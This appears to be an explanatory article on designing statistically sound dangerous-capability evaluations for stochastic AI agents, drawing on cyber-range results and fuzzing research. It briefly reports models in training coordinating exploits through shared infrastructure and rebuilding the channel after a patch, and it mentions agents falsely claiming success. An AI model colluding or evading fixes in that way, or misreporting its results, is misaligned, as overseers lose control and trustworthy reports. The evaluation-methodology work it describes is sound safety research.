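# How to make statistically sound claims about what a stochastic AI agent can and cannot do

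## Why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the usual construction, a large pretrained model inside a loop. On each turn, the software gives the model the goal and the history so far, reads the output as an action (a command, a web search, an edit to a file), carries it out and adds the result to the history. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, memory and loop, is the scaffold, which some authors call a harness. The model together with its scaffold, prompts, tools and budget is a configuration. A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task. A run ends in success, in failure, or when the agent exhausts its budget of tokens, turns, time or money. Tokens are the words and word fragments that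 a language model reads and writes.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to produce a pathogen. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the test should measure what a model adds to the tools and skills an actor already has. Developers run these tests before release, and several have published frameworks that define capability levels in advance and attach safeguards to each. If the evaluators conclude that a model falls short of a level, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the level, the developer may filter misuse, restrict access to vetted customers, tighten security or hold the model back. Underestimating a model's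 capability can therefore put a dangerous model on the market with too little protection, while overestimating it can keep a useful one from people who would benefit.

An agent that attempts the same task several times often succeeds on some runs and fails on others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. An evaluator who ran the earlier version only once would probably have recorded a failure, even though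 the model could take over the whole network.

Other results are consistent across runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network on which those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. An agent whose chance of success is close to zero or one gets the same result on nearly every run. Results vary most when the chance is in between, as it often is for a model that is just acquiring a capability. Decisions about safeguards also depend most on the test in that range.

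### Where the randomness comes from

Much of it comes from the way a language model writes. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action. At temperature 1, given the same customer and the same message, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20%, asks a question 14% and denies the request 2%. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2.

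Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Rounding means that the order of additions and subtractions can change the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit can change which one the software picks.

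Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together). For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, or two to three of the test's 30 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, the variation disappeared.

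Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads inside the processor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation. The company's engineers repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. They attribute the change to batch size. A server combines requests from many users into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects how the additions are grouped. When the engineers sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0, they received 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. After the engineers rewrote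 the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all thousand texts matched, though in a separate speed test the better version of their fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. An evaluator who reaches a model through a provider's servers usually controls neither the batch size nor the arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the effect as a problem for benchmarks.

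Conditions outside the model also vary between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, clocks, retries and timeouts as sources of this variation. In a hacking task, a network scan may finish just before a time limit on one run and just after it on the next, so the agent works from different information. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, has no effect on this variation.

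### A study of 60,000 runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the combined effect of these sources in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. They ran each model-scaffold pair on every problem ten times at each of two temperatures, its recommended temperature and 0, for a total of 60,000 runs (3 models × 2 scaffolds × 2 temperatures × 10 repeats × 500 problems).

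Each of the twelve configurations has ten scores, one for each sweep through the 500 problems, and each score is the share of problems solved. The gap between a configuration's best and worst sweep ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed. If two agents are compared on one sweep each, a gain of two or three points may therefore be noise.

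Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between sweeps in any configuration. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points, against 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. (The abstract's figure of more than 1.5 points at temperature 0 fits only some of the configurations.) DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent also solved fewer problems at temperature 0, 20.4% against 31.4% at its recommended temperature. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to get more consistent results may therefore measure a weaker agent than the one people will use. The scaffold made an even larger difference. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Because the success probability depends on the whole configuration, a figure quoted for a model alone is incomplete.

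The spread is only a point or two because each score is an average over 500 problems. If an agent solves a problem half the time, one run on that problem scores either 0 or 100. The average over 500 such problems would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points, because the good and bad luck mostly cancel. An evaluator with one dangerous task has no other tasks to average over. By the study's estimates for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, five runs would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times, so more than a third of the problems would be solved on some runs and failed on others.

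In the records, small differences between runs also tend to grow, because every token an agent writes becomes part of the input for the next. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, both very early in runs of this length. In one case, Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

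All three models are well below the current frontier, so their exact figures should not carry over to newer models, but the variation does. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs per task by much stronger agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, and treated the earliest run as the recorded score. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 came from tasks where at least one of the other four runs failed. For Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, the count was 21 of 43. The runs came from a public leaderboard, so the researchers did not control the settings, but it would still have been unsafe to read nearly half of this strong model's passes as "it can do this every time".

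### Each run as a coin toss

The simplest useful description treats each run as the toss of a biased coin. The agent succeeds with some unknown probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. If the evaluator makes n runs, the chance of exactly x successes is

P(x) = [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

which statisticians call the binomial distribution. An agent with p = 0.45 gives 3 successes in 10 runs about 17% of the time and 6 in 10 about 16% of the time. Both of AISI's results on "The Last Ones" are thus unremarkable for the same coin.

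A run can be modeled as a coin flip even if server load, timing and sampled tokens differ from run to run. As long as they vary independently across runs, p is the average chance of success over those conditions. The formula requires that one run's result carry no information about another's once p is known, and several things violate this requirement.

Runs may share state. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) covers web agents that store what they learn on one task and use it on later ones, so later results depend on earlier ones. If a scaffold returns a cached reply whenever a request repeats, ten runs are partly copies of each other. Agents can also link runs themselves. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training at OpenAI used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits in a 2026 incident, and agents rebuilt the channel within days of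 the company's patch.

Every run may also use the same environment. In *Business Arena* (2026), a test in which agents trade in a simulated marketplace, differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in scores. Ten runs per model gave a steady average, but all ten took place in one simulated world, so they cannot show how the model would do in a different market. A fault in a shared environment can likewise affect every run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes a setup error that gave it a head start. If the error was present in every run, the twelve successes estimate p for the network with the error, and more runs would not have corrected that estimate.

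Dependence between runs reduces the effective sample size. If any two runs have correlation r, then n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten runs are equivalent to about three and a half independent runs. If an evaluator fixes every source of randomness, r = 1 and ten runs are equivalent to one.

### Four terms for uncertainty

A confidence interval is a range of values for p, calculated from the runs by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Six successes in ten runs give an interval from 26% to 88% by the standard exact method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a comparison of two configurations on the same five tasks. After one run per task, one configuration led the other by 0.054 in average score. After three runs per task, the lead was 0.0035, with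 an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, which includes zero.

An upper confidence bound is the largest success probability p that the runs do not rule out at the stated confidence. Ten runs without a success give a 95% upper bound of 26%, because an agent that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten runs in only about 5% of such experiments. Ten failures are therefore consistent with an agent that succeeds on one run in four.

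Before testing, the evaluator sets a significance level, often 5%, which is the accepted risk of reporting a difference when none exists. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 against 6 would be about 37% by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. That is far above 5%. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, is better evidence that it is more capable.

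Power is the chance that a planned test reaches the right conclusion when a stated alternative is true. Suppose an evaluator plans ten runs and would worry about an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. If the agent does succeed at that rate, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In the other 35% of cases, all ten runs fail, and nobody could tell from the results alone that the agent can succeed.

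### Two older kinds of random search

A fuzzer looks for faults in a program by feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for a crash. Many fuzzers, such as the widely used AFL, keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and alter it further, so early luck shapes the rest of the search. Two campaigns with the same fuzzer, target and time limit can find different faults, or one can find a fault and the other none. An agent that probes a network for a way in also builds on whatever worked earlier, so early luck can affect whether it succeeds before its budget runs out. A failed run therefore does not prove that there was no way in.

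An agent can fail a run because it settles on a mistaken idea in its first few steps and pursues it until its budget runs out, when a fresh start might have succeeded quickly. Stochastic optimizers, which use random moves to search for the best solution to a problem such as finding the cheapest delivery route, can fail in the same way. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, keep a population of candidate solutions, alter them at random and retain the better ones, but some runs get stuck around a mediocre solution. Researchers commonly set a target value and a limit on the number of candidates the optimizer may try, then record whether each run reached the target and how long it took.

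## Stating the claim before testing it

In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at "The Last Ones". From this result, one person could report that the model can take over a corporate network, and another that it usually cannot. Both would be right, because "can" has several meanings. An evaluator has to choose one meaning before deciding what to measure.

Philosophers have separated some of these meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses someone who rolls a six with a fair die. That person was able to roll a six in the simple sense that they did it, but they had no control over the result. Anthony Kenny imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime, and concluded that the player lacks the ability to hit it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*,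 apply the stricter sense to AI. In their account, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". That can be too strict for safety work, because a model that rarely succeeds will probably succeed eventually if it can keep trying and nobody intervenes.

The table lists six claims that "can" may stand for. The values are for a configuration that succeeds at one task on 30% of runs and costs $100 per run.

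| Claim | What to measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Some run has succeeded | One verified success | True after the first success |
| It succeeds at rate p or more | Share of runs that succeed, with a lower confidence bound | 30% |
| It succeeds within k attempts | pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | 97% for k = 10 |
| A success costs less than a stated sum | Expected cost per success | About $333 |
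| It succeeds reliably | pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed | 2.7% for k = 3 |
| It can do a class of tasks | Results on many tasks from the class | Unknown from one task |

Researchers use "capable" for different rows of this table. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats a problem as within an agent's capability if at least one of many runs solves it within a fixed number of interactions with the environment. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task feasible only if the success probability exceeds a set margin, to exclude lucky guesses. An agent that succeeds once in 500 runs could be capable by the first definition but not the second. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, and the share solved all three times.

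A claim about a class of tasks also depends on which tasks are used to represent it. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiner shows Kevin only Yuan vases, the result is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. Likewise, results from a simulated network are evidence about real networks only to the extent that the simulation resembles them.

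### Why successes and failures prove different things

One success verified by the evaluator is enough to show that at least one run has succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability, meaning that the system can do at least this much.

No number of failed runs can prove the opposite claim, that the agent's success probability p is exactly zero. An agent that succeeds on one run in a thousand will fail 100 runs in a row about 90% of the time. However many failures the evaluator collects, some value of p above zero is small enough to make them unsurprising.

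A claim that an agent cannot do a task needs a threshold, p0. If the agent's success probability, p, is at or above p0, "cannot" is false for the purpose at hand. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set this up as a one-sided test. The evaluator assumes that p is at least p0 and rejects that assumption only if the runs contain too few successes to be consistent with it. An agent with p = p0 fails all of n independent runs with probability (1 − p0)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less and every run failed, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that p is below p0.

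A single success proves little about the rate. One success in ten runs shows only that p is at least 0.5%, at 95% confidence. A single success can even be evidence of a low rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example in which a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and 520 prompts yield one harmful output. The higher rate would produce about five on average and the lower rate between two and three, so the single harmful output favors the lower rate by about seven to one.

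Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because better prompting, tools or training may bring out abilities that the evaluators missed. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

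That is a strong argument against saying "this model cannot", but a weaker one against a claim about one configuration, because the original runs did measure what GPT-4 Turbo could do in the original scaffold. But attackers can build a better scaffold, so an evaluator who wants the claim to cover them has to test the best configuration they could plausibly assemble, or show that the agent falls far short of the task. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin of safety for this reason.

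### Deriving the threshold from a threat model

A threat model describes who might misuse an agent, what they would attempt and how often. Suppose attackers will make K independent attempts in total, and the people responsible will tolerate a chance q that at least one succeeds. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Setting this equal to q and solving for p gives the threshold:

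p0 = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/K)

When q is small, p0 is close to q divided by K.

| Attempts (K) | p0 if q = 5% | p0 if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 0.0010% |

With 1,000 attempts and a tolerated 5% chance of at least one success, an agent that succeeds once in 20,000 runs is already close to the limit. The number of attempts, K, should include those by every attacker over the whole period the claim covers. Twenty groups making 50 attempts each give K = 1,000, as does one group with $100,000 to spend on runs that cost $100 each. K can become enormous for a popular model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

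The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If they all target one network, they may all fail because it has no flaw the agent can find. Repeated attempts then help the attacker less than the formula assumes, and p0 is stricter than it needs to be. If the attacker can build on the progress made in failed attempts, repeated attempts help more than the formula assumes and p0 is too lenient.

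An attack can be much more likely to succeed if the attacker keeps their progress after a failure. Suppose an attack has four stages, each try at a stage has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker has 100 tries in total. The chance of completing the attack is about 0.06% if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but 74% if they keep each completed stage.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models. Evaluators had divided a task into four milestones and run each model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone. Every run failed. The paper calculates how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 tries if a failure erases all progress and 10 if it erases none. Both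 figures also assume that the agent does no better in a real attack than from the prepared states, which the test cannot check.

### Attackers who can retry and attackers who cannot

A criminal who scans thousands of small companies for a weak one loses little when a run fails, so the relevant measure is pass@K, or the expected cost per success if money is the main limit. A spy with one chance at a closely watched network depends on the success probability of a single run, because a failure alerts the defender. For the spy, K = 1 and p0 is q. If an agent has p = 5%, the criminal has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, while the spy has a 95% chance of failing.

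Many attackers are between these extremes. If each company blocks an intruder after the third failure, an attacker with 200 possible targets has K = 600. Some attacks require several successes in a row, and pass^k is the right statistic for them. An agent that gets into a server undetected 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting into five undetected.

K = 1 is also too low for an attacker who can rehearse. Someone who can build a copy of the target network can let the agent fail there hundreds of times, then use only the method that worked. Retrying helps less when the attacker cannot recognize a success. Control of a server is easy to confirm, but a faulty recipe for a pathogen may look the same as a working one until someone tries it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts "false success", meaning failed runs in which the agent claims success in its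 final message. An attacker who receives one working plan among 99 false ones must test them to find it.

### How the costs of error set confidence and power

An evaluator gives false reassurance by concluding that an agent's success rate is below p0 when it is not, and raises a false alarm by failing to clear an agent whose rate is below p0. The confidence level limits false reassurance. At 95% confidence, the evaluator will clear an agent whose success rate is exactly p0 at most 5% of the time. Power, the probability of avoiding a false alarm, depends on how far the agent's rate is below p0.

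Suppose p0 is 10% and the evaluator will make the negative claim only if all 29 runs fail. An agent with a 10% success rate would fail all 29 about 4.7% of the time, and the evaluator would then make the claim wrongly. An agent with a 1% success rate would succeed at least once in 25% of such tests, a false alarm that would block a true claim. If the evaluator instead plans 46 runs and allows at most one success, the chance of wrongly making the claim about the 10% agent stays below 5%, while the false-alarm rate for the 1% agent falls to 8%. The extra runs give the test more power. Since the agent may have succeeded once under this plan, "succeeds on fewer than 10% of runs" is more accurate than "cannot".

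Kaur derives the standard of evidence from how harmful each error would be, which the 95% convention ignores. A developer should release a model when the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm of releasing a dangerous model, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the harm of a needless delay. If a dangerous release is 100 times as harmful as a delay, and the developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, the test results must raise the odds that it is safe by a factor of 100. If a dangerous model produces harmful results in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, this takes 915 trials without a harmful result. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097.

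These totals depend heavily on the inputs. If the safe model never produces the harmful result, 459 clean trials are enough in the 1% case, because the two possibilities are easier to tell apart. If the developer initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the original requirement of 915 trials falls to 478. Evaluators who use this method should therefore publish the cost ratio, the starting odds and the safe rate along with the result.

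The consequences of test errors also change during development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, notes that developers may send too many models for further assessment because missing a harmful capability is worse than extra testing. Frequent false alarms can therefore be acceptable in an early screening test. An alarm just before release may delay a product, so a final test needs more power, which usually means more runs. A developer testing one model after another may detect a dangerous capability late because earlier tests gave false reassurance. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the lag between when AI systems cross a danger threshold and when tests detect it.

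### When the threat model is vague

Many evaluators would object that nobody knows K or q, so a threshold of 0.0051% could make a guess about criminals look like a measurement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that capability thresholds may be "fairly abstract" and that designing tests for them takes an enormous amount of threat modeling. The Frontier Model Forum says there is no agreed method for turning even realistic simulations into estimates of real-world risk.

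But a claim that leaves out p0 still implies a value for it. If n runs all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) sets out in general form. The bound is 45% for five runs and 3% for a hundred. An evaluator who writes "cannot" after ten failures has in effect accepted the ten-run bound of 26% as p0. At that rate, an attacker who also makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding. For any n, when every run fails, the evaluator has not ruled out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes n attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims.

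An evaluator can show the remaining uncertainty about K by giving a range. If K could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, then p0 for q = 5% is anywhere from 0.05% to 0.0005%. The evaluator can also work backwards from the number of runs the budget allows. If all 300 runs fail, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that an attacker with five independent attempts has at most about a 5% chance of success. A security expert who could not have named p0 may well be able to judge whether real attackers would stop at five attempts. If they would not, the decision needs more runs or a different kind of evidence.

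### Writing the claim down in advance

The evaluator should record the claim before the first run that counts. An evaluator who has already seen three successes in ten runs can choose reliability as the standard to reassure readers, or pass@10 to alarm them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that their statistical guarantee no longer holds as stated if the evaluator sets the number of trials or the passing rule after seeing results. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before any decision about release.

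The record must also define a trial in a way that matches the attempts counted in K. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply. The hundred prompts make up one trial because they are not independent. To run a second trial, the expert or a colleague must start again with nothing carried over.

The form below is filled in for an invented case in which attackers make ten independent attempts and the tolerated chance that at least one succeeds is 10%.

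| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model and version, scaffold and version, prompts, tools, and a budget of 50 million tokens per run |
| Task | Take over the simulated network from a fresh copy; success means reading a secret file on the last server |
| Threshold rate | p0 = 1.05%, from K = 10 and q = 10%; one attempt is one unattended run |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Planned runs | 285, giving a 97% chance of clearing an agent whose true rate is 0.01% |
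| Decision rule | If no run succeeds, report "below 1.05% for this configuration". If any run succeeds, make no negative claim, report the count and apply the safeguards for this capability. Repeat a run only if the network failed to start. |

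## What fuzzing research teaches about fixing the test conditions

A form like the one above specifies how many runs to make and how to interpret them, but the result also depends on how long each run lasts, what the agent starts with, and how the evaluator recognizes a success. Researchers who test fuzzers can practically run them thousands of times, and they have measured how much such choices matter.

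In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) surveyed 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzers and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers did not mention the number of runs, from which Klees and colleagues inferred that each used only one. Of the 15 that repeated their runs, 12 gave no measure of the spread, and the other three gave confidence intervals but no statistical test. Time limits ranged from an hour to weeks, mostly without a stated reason, and more than half of the papers gave no details of the files their fuzzers started from.

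Klees and colleagues tested whether these faults mattered by rerunning the fuzzer AFL and a modified version, AFLFast, which concentrates on parts of a program that few inputs reach. They tested both on five programs, generally with at least 30 runs of 24 hours for each combination of fuzzer, program and starting file. The experiments took more than 50,000 CPU hours (one CPU hour is one processor core working for an hour).

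### Reruns that reversed the result

One of the five programs was nm, a tool for inspecting compiled code. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. Anyone with only those two runs would have ranked AFL first, but over 30 runs each, the medians were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. On gif2png, an image converter, AFLFast also had the higher median, 51 to 39, but even after 30 day-long runs of each fuzzer, the difference could still have been due to chance.

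The time limit also changed which fuzzer found more crashes. On nm, with three sample files as starting inputs, AFLFast had found a median of 4 crashes after six hours, and no AFL run had found any. After 24 hours, AFL led 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so extra six-hour runs would only have made the researchers more confident in a ranking that had reversed by 24 hours.

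The choice of starting file mattered as much. Fuzzing researchers call this file a seed, which is unrelated to the seed of a random number generator. AFLFast's large lead on nm came from runs that began with an empty file. When both fuzzers began with a small valid program, the medians were 23 for AFL and 24 for AFLFast. On FFmpeg, a video tool, the researchers also tried AFL with its code coverage feedback switched off. This version found nothing from an empty file, but from one generated video it found a median of 5,000 crashing inputs, against 102 for ordinary AFL.

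These figures count crashing inputs, and many inputs can trigger the same bug. AFL counts a crash as "unique" if it takes a new route through the code, so it can count one bug many times. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs for a program called cxxfilt, ran them on 812 versions of it, and noted which code change stopped each crash. Nine bug fixes stopped the crashes from all but about 100 of the inputs. AFLFast had found far more "unique" crashes per run than AFL, a difference that was very unlikely to arise by chance. But it found only slightly more bugs, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6.6% of the time.

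Another method groups crashes by the last few function calls before the program stopped. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, which is closer but still far too many. It would also have discarded one bug, because both inputs that triggered it fell into groups with other bugs. An automatic measure of success can therefore count some successes many times and miss others.

Klees and colleagues acknowledge that their results might have varied less, or more, between runs, time limits and starting files if they had counted bugs throughout. When they reran AFLFast under the original conditions, on programs its developers had tested, the results roughly matched the original ones. On gif2png and FFmpeg, which the developers had not tested, AFLFast had no significant advantage when started from an empty file. The original finding was sound for the original conditions but too narrow to support a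 general claim.

### Two statistics for comparing sets of runs

For comparisons like these, Klees and colleagues recommend the Mann-Whitney U test. Suppose fuzzer A finds 5, 7, 8 and 9 bugs in four runs, and fuzzer B finds 2, 3, 4 and 6. The test compares every run of A with every run of B, for 16 pairs. A wins 15 pairs and loses only the one that matches its 5 bugs against B's 6. U is the number of pairs A wins, with a tie counting as half.

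If the fuzzers were equally good, all 70 ways of dividing the eight results into two groups of four would be equally likely. Two of them give A at least 15 wins and two give B at least 15, so the chance of a result this lopsided is 4/70, or 5.7%. That is just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. The test uses only the order of the results, so they need not follow a bell curve, and one extreme run cannot dominate the outcome.

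The A12 statistic, from Vargha and Delaney, measures the size of the difference:

A12 = U / (number of runs of A × number of runs of B)

A12 estimates the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B, again counting a tie as half, so 0.5 means no difference. Here it is 15/16, or 0.94, which looks like a very large difference, but the evidence for it is thin. With thousands of runs, an A12 of 0.52 could be statistically significant even though the difference is too small to matter in practice.

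With three runs each, there are only 20 ways to divide the results between A and B. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, chance alone would produce a split that clean, in one direction or the other, 2 times in 20, or 10% of the time. So the test can never reach significance at the 5% level, as Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*. They recommend at least ten runs, and prefer permutation tests, which shuffle the results between the groups, or bootstrap tests, which resample them. The extra runs matter more than the change of test, because an exact permutation test on three runs each has the same 20 arrangements and so the same minimum p-value of 10%.

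Most agent runs end in success or failure. For such results, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) recommends Fisher's exact test together with the odds ratio. The odds are successes divided by failures, and the odds ratio is one system's odds divided by the other's. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that succeeded on "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts had odds of 6/4 and 3/7, so the odds ratio is 3.5. Mann-Whitney and A12 are more useful for graded results, such as how many of that network's 32 steps each run completed.

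### What changed after 2018

To check whether researchers had followed the advice, Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers, drawn at random from 289 that appeared at seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Of the 150, 63% reported no statistical test, 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Only 37% used Mann-Whitney and 10% used A12, although the field recommends both. In 15% of the papers, Mann-Whitney was applied to five runs or fewer, where it has little power.

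The same team then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. The team had picked papers that caught its attention during the review, so eight out of eight is not a failure rate for the field. The individual faults are more informative:

- **An altered environment.** MemLock searches for bugs that exhaust memory. Its developers had lowered a memory limit for one target program without mentioning it in the paper, and the crashes they reported for that program did not appear at the normal limit.
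- **A weak comparison.** FuzzJIT's developers reported that it covered 16% to 33% more code than a rival, Fuzzilli. The reproduction found 2% to 12% less. The team suspects that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.
- **An idea that added nothing measurable.** DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide how to alter inputs. When the team replaced the algorithm with random choices, performance did not change significantly.
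- **A biased measuring tool.** FishFuzz appeared to cover 8.44% more of one program than AFL++ did. The lead shrank to 1.69% when the team measured both with a standard version of the program. The original version contained extra code for which only FishFuzz had kept inputs.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) recommend testing fuzzers on at least 10 representative programs, with at least 10 runs of each fuzzer on each program (preferably 20) and at least 12 hours per run (preferably 24). They ran each of 10 fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 programs, for 23 hours per run. The rankings after one hour agreed only moderately with the final rankings, but those after 12 hours agreed very strongly.

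The same experiment tested whether the amount of code a fuzzer covers, a popular substitute for counting bugs, is a reliable measure. As a fuzzer covered more code, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation above 0.9. Yet when Böhme and colleagues compared pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the fuzzer that covered more code found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them. Evaluators who score agents by partial progress face the same risk, because the agent that completes more steps of an attack on average may not be the one that finishes it more often.

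Even 20 runs can be too few. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues collected nine repeats of one comparison, each planned with 20 runs of 11 fuzzers on 22 programs. Only one program had the same ranking in all nine repeats. In one case, the second-best fuzzer dropped to ninth. They estimate that 20 runs can distinguish only about 55% of fuzzer pairs.

### The same faults in agent evaluations

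The table matches each fault with its counterpart in a test of an agent.

| Fault in a fuzzing study | Counterpart in an agent evaluation | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| One run per program | One run per task | Repeat each task from a fresh copy and report every result |
| Time limit too short | Budget too small for the task | Set the budget from the threat model and record when each success came |
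| Unreported starting file | Unreported hints, files or passwords | Publish the starting state and test more than one |
| Outdated or missing rival | No baseline | Run ordinary tools without the model, and a solver known to succeed |
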